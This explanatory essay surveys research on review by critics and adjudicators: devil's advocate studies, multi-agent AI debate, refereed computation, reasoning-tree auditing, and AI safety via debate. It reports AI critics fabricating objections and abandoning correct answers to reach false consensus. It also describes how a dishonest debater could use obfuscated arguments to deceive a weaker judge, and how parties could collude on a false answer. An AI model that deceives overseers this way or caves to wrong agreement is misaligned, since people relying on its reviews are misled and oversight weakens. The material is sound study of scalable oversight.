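Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured low compensation in a case. She believed she was exchanging arguments with other people, but the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Two of the supposed others agreed with her. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated each person's own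 ideas from paraphrases of what she had read.

The abstract of a study comparing the same three conditions, quoted in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, reports that genuine dissent produced a larger share of original thoughts and more consideration of the opposing position. The devil's advocate led people to think of further support for their initial view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a later experiment on the quantity and quality of people's solutions. According to Varol (2018), only genuine dissent improved them.

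Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement among group members did more than a devil's advocate to reduce groups' tendency to seek out information that confirmed their preference.

However, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two literature reviews in which devil's advocacy did improve group decisions. They suggest that the benefit might come from the structure it gives a discussion. So an appointed critic may be better than none, even if it is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

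Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. The closest substitute for real dissent she describes is a practice at an investment firm. After deciding to buy a stock, staff spend several days writing out why the decision is wrong, then have to answer questions about what they wrote.

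How much a critic's sincerity matters depends on the objection. A counterexample refutes a formula whether or not the critic who offers it is sincere, so an AI model told to attack a proof can be useful even if it is only playing a part. Sincerity matters more when an objection rests on judgment, such as whether a safety test resembles real use, because the other critics then have to be willing to reconsider. For those questions, a critic who reached a negative verdict alone in the first round is preferable to one told to object. There is still some reason to assign roles, since Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely.

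### What open discussion does to AI critics

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, several AI models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a vote on the first answers alone, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions.

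With Qwen2.5-7B, voting without discussion averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single model. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%, respectively. Debate did slightly better than voting on some question sets, including medical questions with Qwen. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored nearly the same on four question sets.

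Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. Each time the agent sees someone give an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Their theorem assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, as it does when all the agents are identical and see everyone's answers. The agent's expected belief in the right answer then stays the same from one round to the next, so the belief is what mathematicians call a *martingale*.

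Suppose an agent puts weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5. It sees one answer from an identical agent.

- With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6.
- The expected belief is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the same as before.

Any one debate can still move towards the truth or away from it. The theorem rules out a tendency in either direction.

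A lone objector may give way even if the panel's average belief is not expected to change. Choi and colleagues show that this average can still be a martingale when the agents differ, provided that every agent sees all the others and all start with the same total weight. Each of the nine critics in the opening example might start with a total weight of 10, with the objector putting 9 on "faulty" and 1 on "sound" and the other eight doing the reverse. The average belief that the derivation is faulty would then be 19%, and it would be expected to stay there. But the objector's own belief would be expected to fall from 90% to 56% after one round and to 44% after two, while the others' would rise only from 10% to 16%. All nine critics would then lean towards approval, although nobody had checked the sign.

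The agents in the model count answers and never examine reasons, so the theorem describes slow averaging. The model leaves out a critic who tests the formula by substituting 5, 3 and 1. The experiments are more troubling than the theorem, because real language models could read each other's reasoning and still gained little. On formal logic questions, the average accuracy of the individual Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, whereas a martingale's expected accuracy would have stayed the same.

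Choi and colleagues also tried locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. The rule can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, and it inflates debate's accuracy by giving each agent several attempts and keeping the first correct answer. Still, the result suggests that agents often reach a right answer and then abandon it. Another rule, which has agents keep any answer that matches the majority, raised accuracy to 75%, but majority answers don't need protection in a review.

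### Confidence and diversity

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replied in January 2026 with *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, which keeps the same mathematical model but lets agents state their confidence and gives confident answers more weight. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds.

In the example above, suppose a right answer now adds 1.5 to its weight and a wrong one adds 0.5. The expected belief becomes 0.6 × 4.5/6.5 + 0.4 × 3/5.5, which is about 0.63. If the wrong answers are the more confident ones, the same calculation gives 0.57 and discussion does harm. AI models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to give accurate confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use each other's scores. Asking untrained critics how sure they are may not work.

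Their other change was to start with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that included the most distinct ones. This makes a right answer more likely at the start, though it does not break the martingale. The share of questions on which at least one of the five initial answers was right rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama.

Together, the two changes beat a majority vote by about 2.5 percentage points on average across the reported tests. This gain is modest, and it was measured on two small models after special training, using only questions with short answers. For a review, the more useful lesson is probably to keep unusual first-round objections as well as common ones.

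In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile the martingale with an earlier theory in which debate helps because at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative, and the others treat that answer as evidence. Discussion between interchangeable agents is neutral, but it can spread a good answer that one agent already has. The pilot experiment is consistent with this, since groups did much better when one member was right. To save money, Yoa and colleagues start a discussion only when a leading model seems unsure. In a review, that rule would skip discussion when the leading critic is confidently wrong.

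### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill tested a small discussion between AI agents about code. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer looks for faults, and an auditor checks the review for false alarms and missed bugs. (Qiu and Gill call the auditor the critic, but the reviewer is also a critic in the sense used so far.) The reviewer and the auditor exchange messages until they agree, for up to five rounds, and nobody may edit the code during the discussion. The main agent then makes changes and the review starts again, unless the reviewer and the auditor agreed straight away that there was nothing to fix. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they probably shared many blind spots.

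This worked well for writing code. On 105 programming tasks, the main agent's programs passed 87% of the time, compared with 82% for MARS, which uses three separate reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their reports. The figure was 77% with no review and 75% with two independent reviewers. Collecting independent reviews is therefore not enough by itself, although a gap of five percentage points is only about five tasks.

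A bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, shows what the auditor can add. Clearing a chart erased settings that kept some labels hidden. An agent working alone and the MARS team both restored the settings after they were erased, and both repairs failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Qiu and Gill's method started with the same mistake, but the auditor objected. The agents then removed the code that erased the settings, and theirs was the only repair of the three that passed.

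The method did much worse at reviewing other people's code. Qiu and Gill used 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and measured how well the agents' comments matched those of the human reviewers. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the agents' comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the agents found. The original method scored 0.457, below a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503).

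In one pull request, the reviewer approved the code, but the auditor raised a bug that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident general argument about the file and cited no code. In response, the auditor changed its verdict to "agree", and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, reported the same bug.

In another case, agreement let weak objections through. The reviewer found one real bug and raised two or three vague worries. The auditor accepted all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The AI judge marked three of the review's five comments as fabricated.

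Both are cases of *false consensus*, in which critics agree because they have given in to each other, not because the evidence has settled the point. The original instructions let the auditor answer only "agree" or "disagree". Qiu and Gill replaced those two answers with three replies, each requiring the reviewer to do something specific.

| Auditor's reply | When the auditor may use it | What the reviewer must do |
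|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every reported bug is real and nothing is missing | Keep every reported bug unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | The auditor can cite code that contradicts a reported bug | Revise or drop the report |
| Disagree, with a concern | The auditor has a doubt but no code to support it | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep it, or cite code that refutes it and drop it |

With the new instructions, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. The number of agents and their connections stayed the same.

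These replies mainly govern doubts about bugs that the reviewer has already reported. The lost bug was instead a new one that the auditor found after the reviewer had reported nothing. For such cases, another line in the revised instructions tells the reviewer to include any missed bug that the auditor adds. This keeps the reviewer from talking the auditor out of a real bug, but it also leaves the reviewer no clear way to reject an invented one. Qiu and Gill did not test this line separately from the three replies, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

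The improvement is also less certain than it appears from the scores, because Qiu and Gill rewrote the instructions to fix failures they found in these 100 pull requests, then measured the result on the same 100. The new wording may suit this set better than others. They also tested the method on 500 repository bugs, but with the old instructions. It solved 75.2% of them, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an agent working alone.

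F1 is an awkward measure for minority objections. If an agent finds a real bug that the human reviewer missed, its comment matches nothing in the human's review and may lower the score.

Even so, a rule against answering an objection without evidence is easy to add and explain, and it addresses a failure that Qiu and Gill observed. It also suits reviews of other kinds of work. If one critic questions a step in a proof, a colleague who wants to dismiss the objection should have to point to the line that justifies the step. If neither side can produce evidence, the objection should stay open, which the rule for concerns in the table does not allow.

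### The cost of asking for objections

A process that asks for objections will get some that are invented or trivial. These take time to check and can damage good work. In another of Qiu and Gill's cases, the task was to add one option to part of Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a different function separately. That case was outside the task, but the auditor did not say so, and the main agent changed the code to handle it. The result failed the hidden tests. An agent working alone had made a smaller change that passed.

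The obvious remedy is to filter objections before anyone spends time on them, but filters are most likely to remove a sound objection that only one critic raised. Suppose each of five critics independently has a 25% chance of noticing a particular fault. At least one critic will notice it 76% of the time, but two or more will notice it only 37% of the time. A rule that keeps only objections raised by at least two critics would discard this fault in just over half the cases where the panel found it.

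Another AI model used as the filter has a similar weakness, because it may share the blind spot that made the other critics miss the fault. It could be right about most objections and still reject the one that identifies this fault.

Filtering by evidence is safer, but it can put objections about omissions at a disadvantage. A critic can't quote a missing condition the way they can quote a line with a wrong sign. In such cases, the organiser can ask for other evidence, such as the place where the proof relies on the condition and an example in which the condition fails.

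It also helps to let a critic improve an objection before anyone rejects it. An AI critic with only a vague suspicion can try once more to find a counterexample or run the code. Duplicate objections can go under one heading as long as their reasons remain separate, because two critics may doubt the same claim for different reasons and only one may be right.

If there are still too many objections to examine, the organiser can rank them instead of deleting any. Those that are quick to check or would undermine the main result go first. The rest stay on the record, marked as unexamined, so that nobody assumes they have been refuted.

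## Narrowing a disagreement to one step that can be checked

When someone defends the work against an objection, the adjudicator has to consider two arguments, which may each run to several pages and have almost everything in common. An adjudicator who compares them as wholes has to read a lot that isn't in dispute and can easily favour the longer or better written one. It is usually better to find the step where they differ and rule on that.

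Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same 1,000 invoices in the same order and get different totals. Their manager can compare the two running totals after invoice 500, which is quicker than adding up all 1,000 again. If the running totals match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and if they differ, it starts in the first half. Repeating this halving, a procedure called *bisection*, narrows the disagreement to one invoice after ten halvings, so the manager has to check only one addition.

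### Refereed delegation of computation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) applies this idea to a client with a weak computer who asks several powerful servers to run a program and trusts none of them. The method guarantees that the client can determine the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. A later article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives the method its name.

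Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, set out the version for two servers, A and B:

1. A and B run the program from the same starting *state*, meaning the full contents of the machine's memory.
2. Each reports a *hash* of its final state. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find two different states with the same one. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
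3. If they differ, the referee asks both servers for the hash of their state halfway through. Matching hashes place the disagreement in the second half, and different hashes place it in the first.
4. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it contains a single step.
5. A supplies the pieces of memory which that step reads or changes. The referee checks them against the hash that both servers accept, runs the step and compares the result with A's claim. A wins if they match, and B wins if they don't.

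Suppose the program takes 1,000,000 steps and B falsifies its state at step 700,000 and at every step after that.

| Round | Referee compares the states after step | Do they match? | Stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,000 to 750,000 |
| 4 | 687,500 | Yes | 687,500 to 750,000 |
| 5 | 718,750 | No | 687,500 to 718,750 |
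| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,000 | No | 699,999 to 700,000 |

It takes 20 rounds because 20 doublings of one step give 1,048,576. A program a thousand times longer would need only ten more.

An honest A is bound to win, however well B argues. All of A's states are correct, so the state that both servers accept after step 699,999 is correct. Running step 700,000 from there gives A's result, not B's. B can choose where to start lying, but its states must change from correct to incorrect at some step, and the search ends at such a step.

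The number of dishonest servers doesn't matter either. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the method to training AI models, points out that a client who referees disputes needs only one honest server, whereas a client who takes a majority vote needs most of the servers to be honest.

Arun and colleagues first find the training step where two servers' results begin to differ, then the single operation within that step. The referee runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Each server sends a batch of up to about 100 hashes at once, and the referee looks for the first mismatch, which takes fewer rounds than repeated halving. Cutting the stretch into 100 parts each time would reduce a million steps to one in three rounds. Sending more per round to reduce the number of rounds also makes sense in a review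 where each round means waiting for a person to reply.

### What the guarantee depends on

The steps have to be deterministic, so that anyone who runs a step from the same state gets the same result. Even ordinary computer arithmetic can break this condition. Computers round after each operation, so in the usual format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can report different hashes, and the referee would rule against one of them.

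Arun and colleagues solve this by forcing every chip to use the same order, which made a small Llama model take about 60% longer to run on one type of chip. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, instead accept small differences. They measure how far honest results vary between chips, narrow the dispute to one operation and then apply one of two tests. The first, a worst-case bound on rounding error, takes little computation to check, but it is loose, and up to 2.4% of their simulated attacks on one language model got past it. The second, a vote by a small committee using the measured tolerances, stopped every attack, but most of the committee's members have to be honest. Accepting small differences therefore brings back some of the trust in majorities, although here only for one small operation.

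*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model completed the same prompt differently depending on which other requests the computer was processing at the same time. The likely cause is a rounding difference that changed which of two almost equally likely words came next, after which the texts diverged. The experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how common this is. But it does show that reviewers can't settle a step of reasoning by asking the same model to repeat it and looking for an exact match.

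The other technical condition is binding commitments. Without them, a server that is about to lose could change its account of the earlier steps. A hash of the whole memory prevents this, but the referee can't read the whole memory to check one item. The servers therefore use a *Merkle tree*. They hash each item, then each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash remains at the top. To prove the value of one item among a million, a server supplies about 20 neighbouring hashes, and the referee recomputes the path to the top.

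The guarantee also fails if no server is honest. If the servers all give wrong answers but disagree, the procedure exposes all but one and accepts the last one's answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to referee.

### Many parties

With more than two parties, the referee can eliminate liars one at a time, but 300 liars could then force one honest party through 300 rounds of dispute. A knockout tournament among the same 301 parties takes nine rounds, because each round halves the field and nine rounds are enough for up to 512 parties.

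Nehab and Teixeira explain why a simple knockout tournament fails. Parties who report the same final answer have nothing to dispute, so they have to play as a team. A dishonest party can join the honest party's team by reporting the right final answer, then lose on purpose by giving false intermediate states, which eliminates the honest party too.

They fix this by making every party commit at the start to its entire sequence of states. Only parties with identical sequences form a team, and the referee checks every reply against that commitment, so no member can lose on purpose. In their test on a program of about ten billion instructions, one honest party beat 300 dishonest ones in a little over two hours, with all parties running on one machine. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (Agrawal, Neu and colleagues, 2022) uses similar trees of commitments to let a digital wallet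 find the first point where two versions of a blockchain's history differ.

The failed tournament is another reason to keep critics' arguments separate when they agree on a verdict. If one critic speaks for both, a sound objection can be rejected along with a bad one.

Parties sometimes dispute data instead of steps. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies how to choose the better of two predictive models when finding the true values is expensive, for example when it takes a laboratory experiment to see how two proteins interact. In the paper's simplest method, two parties report what they say are the true values for the same sample of cases. If their reports differ, the researcher checks one of the disputed values, then uses all the values from the party that was right about it. One experiment is enough because one of the parties is assumed to be honest.

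An adjudicator can use the same single check, but passing it isn't enough reason to trust a critic's other claims, because a critic who is right about one disputed value may make an honest mistake about the next.

### Finding the split between arguments in words

Arguments in English have no memory states to hash, but they do have steps, and two arguments often share their first few. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that uses this. Several AI agents answer the same question and write out their reasoning, and the system then works in four stages:

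1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps, each meant to contain one calculation, fact or inference.
2. It merges the answers into a tree. Starting from the first step, it compares the meaning of each new step with the steps already at that point, using a numerical similarity score. A close enough match joins the existing branch, and anything else starts a new one.
3. Wherever the tree splits, it gives another AI model, the auditor, the steps that the branches share and the next few steps of each branch.
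4. The auditor picks the branch with the better support, and the system follows that branch to the next split, until it reaches a final answer.

In one example about sharing pizzas, a majority vote chose a wrong answer. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another because it counted a person, Kate, without any basis in the problem. Putting the competing steps side by side makes both mistakes obvious, though they are easy to miss in a full page of reasoning.

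Yang and colleagues report results separately for problems where the majority was right and problems where only a minority was right. GSM8K contains school word problems, and AMC contains harder competition problems. The ordinary AI judge in the table compares the agents' complete answers.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
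| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary AI judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AI model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The GSM8K results strongly support narrowing. The ordinary judge overturned many correct majorities and rarely picked a correct minority's answer. To beat a plain vote, it would need about three problems with a correct minority for every two with a correct majority. AgentAuditor would need only one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities. Its advantage is much smaller on AMC, where the ordinary judge was already fairly good at recognising a correct minority. AgentAuditor also processed 45% less text than the judge because it read only short extracts around each split instead of every agent's full reasoning.

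Narrowing may explain only part of the improvement. Because AI models tend to prefer the branch with more supporters, Yang and colleagues also trained auditors on pairs of right and wrong branches, chosen so that popularity didn't indicate which was right. Their auditor still sees how many agents support each branch, along with an instruction to ignore popularity, but an organiser could leave the number out.

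These tests used only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, usually in panels of three agents. The gains were smaller for stronger models. After the agents had debated GSM8K problems, AgentAuditor beat a majority vote by 3.7 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but by only 0.4 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already right 94% of the time. It isn't clear how much narrowing would help today's strongest models on problems that are hard for them.

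The method also can't produce an answer that no agent gave. On AMC, AgentAuditor raised accuracy after debate from 19% to 25%. It usually chose the correct answer when one of the agents had given it, so most of the remaining errors must be on problems that every agent got wrong.

### When there is no shared state

Refereed delegation compares hashes, which match only if the states are identical, while AgentAuditor relies on how similar the wording is. In the opening example, the faulty line reads a − b − c, and a critic who does the algebra correctly writes a − b + c. Because the two lines differ by only one character, AgentAuditor may treat them as the same step and merge the branches where they disagree.

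Mistakenly separating two steps that mean the same thing only adds an unnecessary comparison, so it is safer to require a very close match before merging steps, and to compare formulas, numbers and quoted conditions exactly. When two critics disagree, the organiser can also ask both to confirm, in the same words, the last statement they agree on. This often reveals that they have been using a term differently, which may be the whole disagreement.

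A statement that both sides have confirmed can still be false. The referee of a computation can rely on steps that both servers accept because one of the servers is honest and therefore correct. But critics who share a blind spot can honestly accept the same false step, and a search for differences will miss it. Random checks on undisputed steps offer some protection.

Some arguments differ from the first premise onward. One critic might defend a formula by induction while another attacks it with a numerical example. The tree then splits at its root, and the auditor sees only the opening steps of two unrelated arguments. Those steps may all be correct, so it is better to look for a specific case where the two arguments imply different results. In the opening example, one set of numbers settles the question, and nobody has to match the steps of the two derivations.

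### Disagreement Resolution

The parties can also look for where they differ themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with two strong AI models as experts and a weaker one as judge. The experts first answer a question separately. If they disagree, they have up to five turns to resolve it. In each turn, an expert reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. The expert then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

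An exchange can end in three ways:

- *Truth consensus*: both experts settle on the right answer.
- *Agreement trap*: both settle on the wrong answer.
- *Disagreement collapse*: they still disagree after the last turn, and the judge has to choose.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used a form of debate in which each expert had to defend its first answer throughout, so every debate ended in disagreement. The questions were difficult multiple-choice problems from three collections, mostly in science and other graduate-level subjects. The researchers kept only questions that one expert initially answered correctly and the other incorrectly.

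| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both experts | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| The better expert alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judges and question sets, but the results depended heavily on the experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as the experts, it beat debate by 21 percentage points. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it beat debate by only 4 points, and the judge did better than with either method when it read the two experts' separate arguments.

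As the last row of the table shows, an organiser who knew which expert was better could have skipped the exchange. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. Its average accuracy across them was about 59%, compared with 50% for always following the same expert. The exchanges therefore helped on average, but on the hardest question set GPT-4o and Claude scored about 35%, which is worse than chance.

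The benefit also depended on having a weak judge. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Disagreement Resolution scored about 6 points higher than debate under the weakest judges, but about 3 or 4 points lower under stronger ones, which could make better use of a full debate.

### When both parties agree on the wrong answer

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rarely had to choose between the experts. They reached agreement in 607 of 619 exchanges, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. The judge's accuracy was about 63%, so in more than a third of the exchanges both experts must have ended up with the wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right one.

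GPT-4o gave way especially often, switching to the other expert's answer in 86% of its turns, including 36% in which it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The experts' stated confidence was little help in spotting wrong answers, because they were usually confident when they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, so a wrong answer given with high confidence has a squared error of 0.75², or 0.56. The average for turns that ended on a wrong answer was about 0.5.

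Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts are honestly trying to find the answer, and they accept that neither their method nor debate is safe against a dishonest expert. These results show that honesty is not enough, because an honest expert can be talked out of a correct answer, whereas an honest server in a computation never gives up a correct state.

When a critic drops an objection, the new agreement can be treated as another claim to check. The critic should name the fact or step that changed its mind, and the adjudicator should examine that instead of accepting the agreement. If there is no such fact or step, the original objection is still open.

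Incentives could discourage collusion, at least where a referee can check the result exactly. In *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019), a client pays two parties a modest amount if their reports match. If the reports differ, the client narrows the dispute to a small part of the computation, then pays the winner far more and the loser nothing. So if the two parties plan to submit the same made-up answer, each has a strong reason to break the plan and do the work. Kong and colleagues prove that self-interested parties will report honestly under this scheme, provided they can't make binding side deals.

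An organiser could copy this by giving a critic extra credit for a sound objection that breaks a unanimous verdict. But if the adjudicator is fallible, the same reward encourages critics to invent objections that merely look sound. It also doesn't help when two critics sincerely believe the same wrong answer.

### Choosing a crux that decides the dispute

The idea of a crux comes from a technique for conversations between people. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, advises two people who disagree to look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to both their views, and then to discuss that statement instead of the original. A handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative", and the technique is better as a way to frame a dispute than as a tested method for settling one.

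A medical example shows how narrowing a disagreement can work in a review, and how it can go wrong. Suppose a paper claims that a drug halves the relapse rate. In the trial, 40 of the 100 patients on a placebo relapsed. Of the 100 patients on the drug, 10 left early and 18 of the other 90 (20%) relapsed. One critic objects that the calculation leaves out the ten patients who left early. A second critic defends the paper.

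Checking whether the authors left them out won't settle the dispute. Anyone can confirm in a minute that they did, but the defender can accept this and still maintain that the drug halves relapses.

To find a better question, the organiser can ask each side what result would change its mind. Half of the placebo group's rate is 20 relapses per 100 patients. The drug group already has 18, so the claim holds only if no more than two of the ten missing patients relapsed. Both critics should accept that test before anyone looks up the number. If one of them would keep the same verdict whatever the number is, then the number is not a crux for that critic, and the disagreement is about something else.

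Working out the crux can also show that the claim is too strong. Even if all ten missing patients relapsed, the drug group's rate would be 28%, still well below 40%. The dispute is therefore about the word "halves", and claiming a smaller effect could avoid it.

Some disagreements have no such crux. Two critics may weigh a dozen small considerations differently, none of them decisive. Or an argument may be what AI debate researchers call obfuscated, meaning it contains a flaw that neither side can locate. The drug trial has a clear crux, but if nobody knows what happened to the ten patients, the objection stays unresolved, and the adjudicator can record exactly which number would settle it.

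## Debate before a weaker adjudicator

Narrowing a dispute to one step settles it only if the adjudicator can tell who is right about that step. An editor who has never studied category theory may be unable to judge a single line of a category theory proof, and a person overseeing an AI model may understand its work less well than the model does. Such an adjudicator has to learn about the work from the parties arguing over it, and one of them may be mistaken or dishonest.

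### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a debate game for a judge weaker than the debaters. Two AI models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Neither model has to defend an assigned side, so both may give the same answer. The game is meant for training. If true answers win more often, models that play it many times should learn to give them.

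The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Anyone defending a false claim must rely on a false premise or a bad inference. An opponent can therefore keep challenging the weakest support until the dispute reaches a point simple enough for the adjudicator to check.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. This is bisection again, with Bob choosing the half each time, and after about 20 halvings Alice is wrong about whether one particular number is prime. The adjudicator only has to do some addition and test that number.

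Irving and colleagues also prove a general theorem about an adjudicator whose work can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If this adjudicator hears from one model, it can settle questions whose answers have a short proof it can check. If it hears a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long that takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. The answer depends on a vast tree of possible games, but perfect players have already taken the whole tree into account, so the adjudicator only has to watch one game and count the score.

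Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms. In their one experiment, the adjudicator was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit at the start and won whenever the adjudicator guessed wrong. A review can easily copy the rule that each side must commit to a specific claim before the argument begins.

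### How little the adjudicator has to read

A debate transcript can be very long, so it matters how much of it the adjudicator has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no entries) that an adjudicator must inspect to reach the right decision. They prove that, for every problem that a debate of reasonable length can decide, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits.

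Their method is *cross-examination*. Suppose the disputed result comes from a circuit with a million logic gates, each combining two bits into one.

1. Alice writes down the output of all one million gates.
2. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits.
3. The adjudicator reads Bob's 20 bits, then Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

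This takes 23 bits in total. In general, a circuit with s gates needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. No method can do much better, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the adjudicator must read at least log₂(n) bits.

The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest one can always force the right outcome, so Bob is certain to find any error in Alice's record. It also assumes that the adjudicator never misjudges a gate, and the measure leaves out the work of writing and searching the million entries. The result therefore shows how little the adjudicator needs to read when the critic is perfect. It does not show that a busy editor can decide a real dispute after reading 23 words.

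### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption about Bob can fail badly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano explain how this happens with obfuscated arguments, which have a flaw that neither side can locate.

An author might claim that a 300-digit number N is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The critic can quickly show that the claim is false. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. Computers can run tests like this on very long numbers, but factoring such numbers can be far beyond what they can do.

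If N had a factor other than 1 and itself, it would have one with at most 150 digits. To support the false claim, the author splits the candidate factors up to that size into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. The critic has to dispute one, but can't tell which is false without factoring N, so it has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right. The author then splits the chosen range into ten again, and after about 150 rounds only one candidate is left. The adjudicator divides N by it, gets a remainder and rules for the author. The critic was honest and right about N, but its chance of winning was about one in 10¹⁵⁰.

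Bob won the dispute about counting primes because he knew the right count for every half. The honest server in refereed computation has likewise computed every intermediate state. But the critic here knows only that the conclusion is false, which doesn't help it choose a range.

If a critic could win just by saying that there must be an error somewhere, any critic could defeat any long, sound argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that, to the adjudicator, an obfuscated argument looks nearly identical to an honest one, because almost all of its steps are correct too. Checking all the steps would expose the error, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short computation by an AI model can expand into more human-checkable steps than the model could ever write out.

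Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number example would defeat a real debate, because the critic could probably persuade the adjudicator that its test is reliable. They worry more about the debates people held on physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right and otherwise has about an even chance of being true, then assumes it and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the argument contains several false assumptions that all sound like things an honest person would say.

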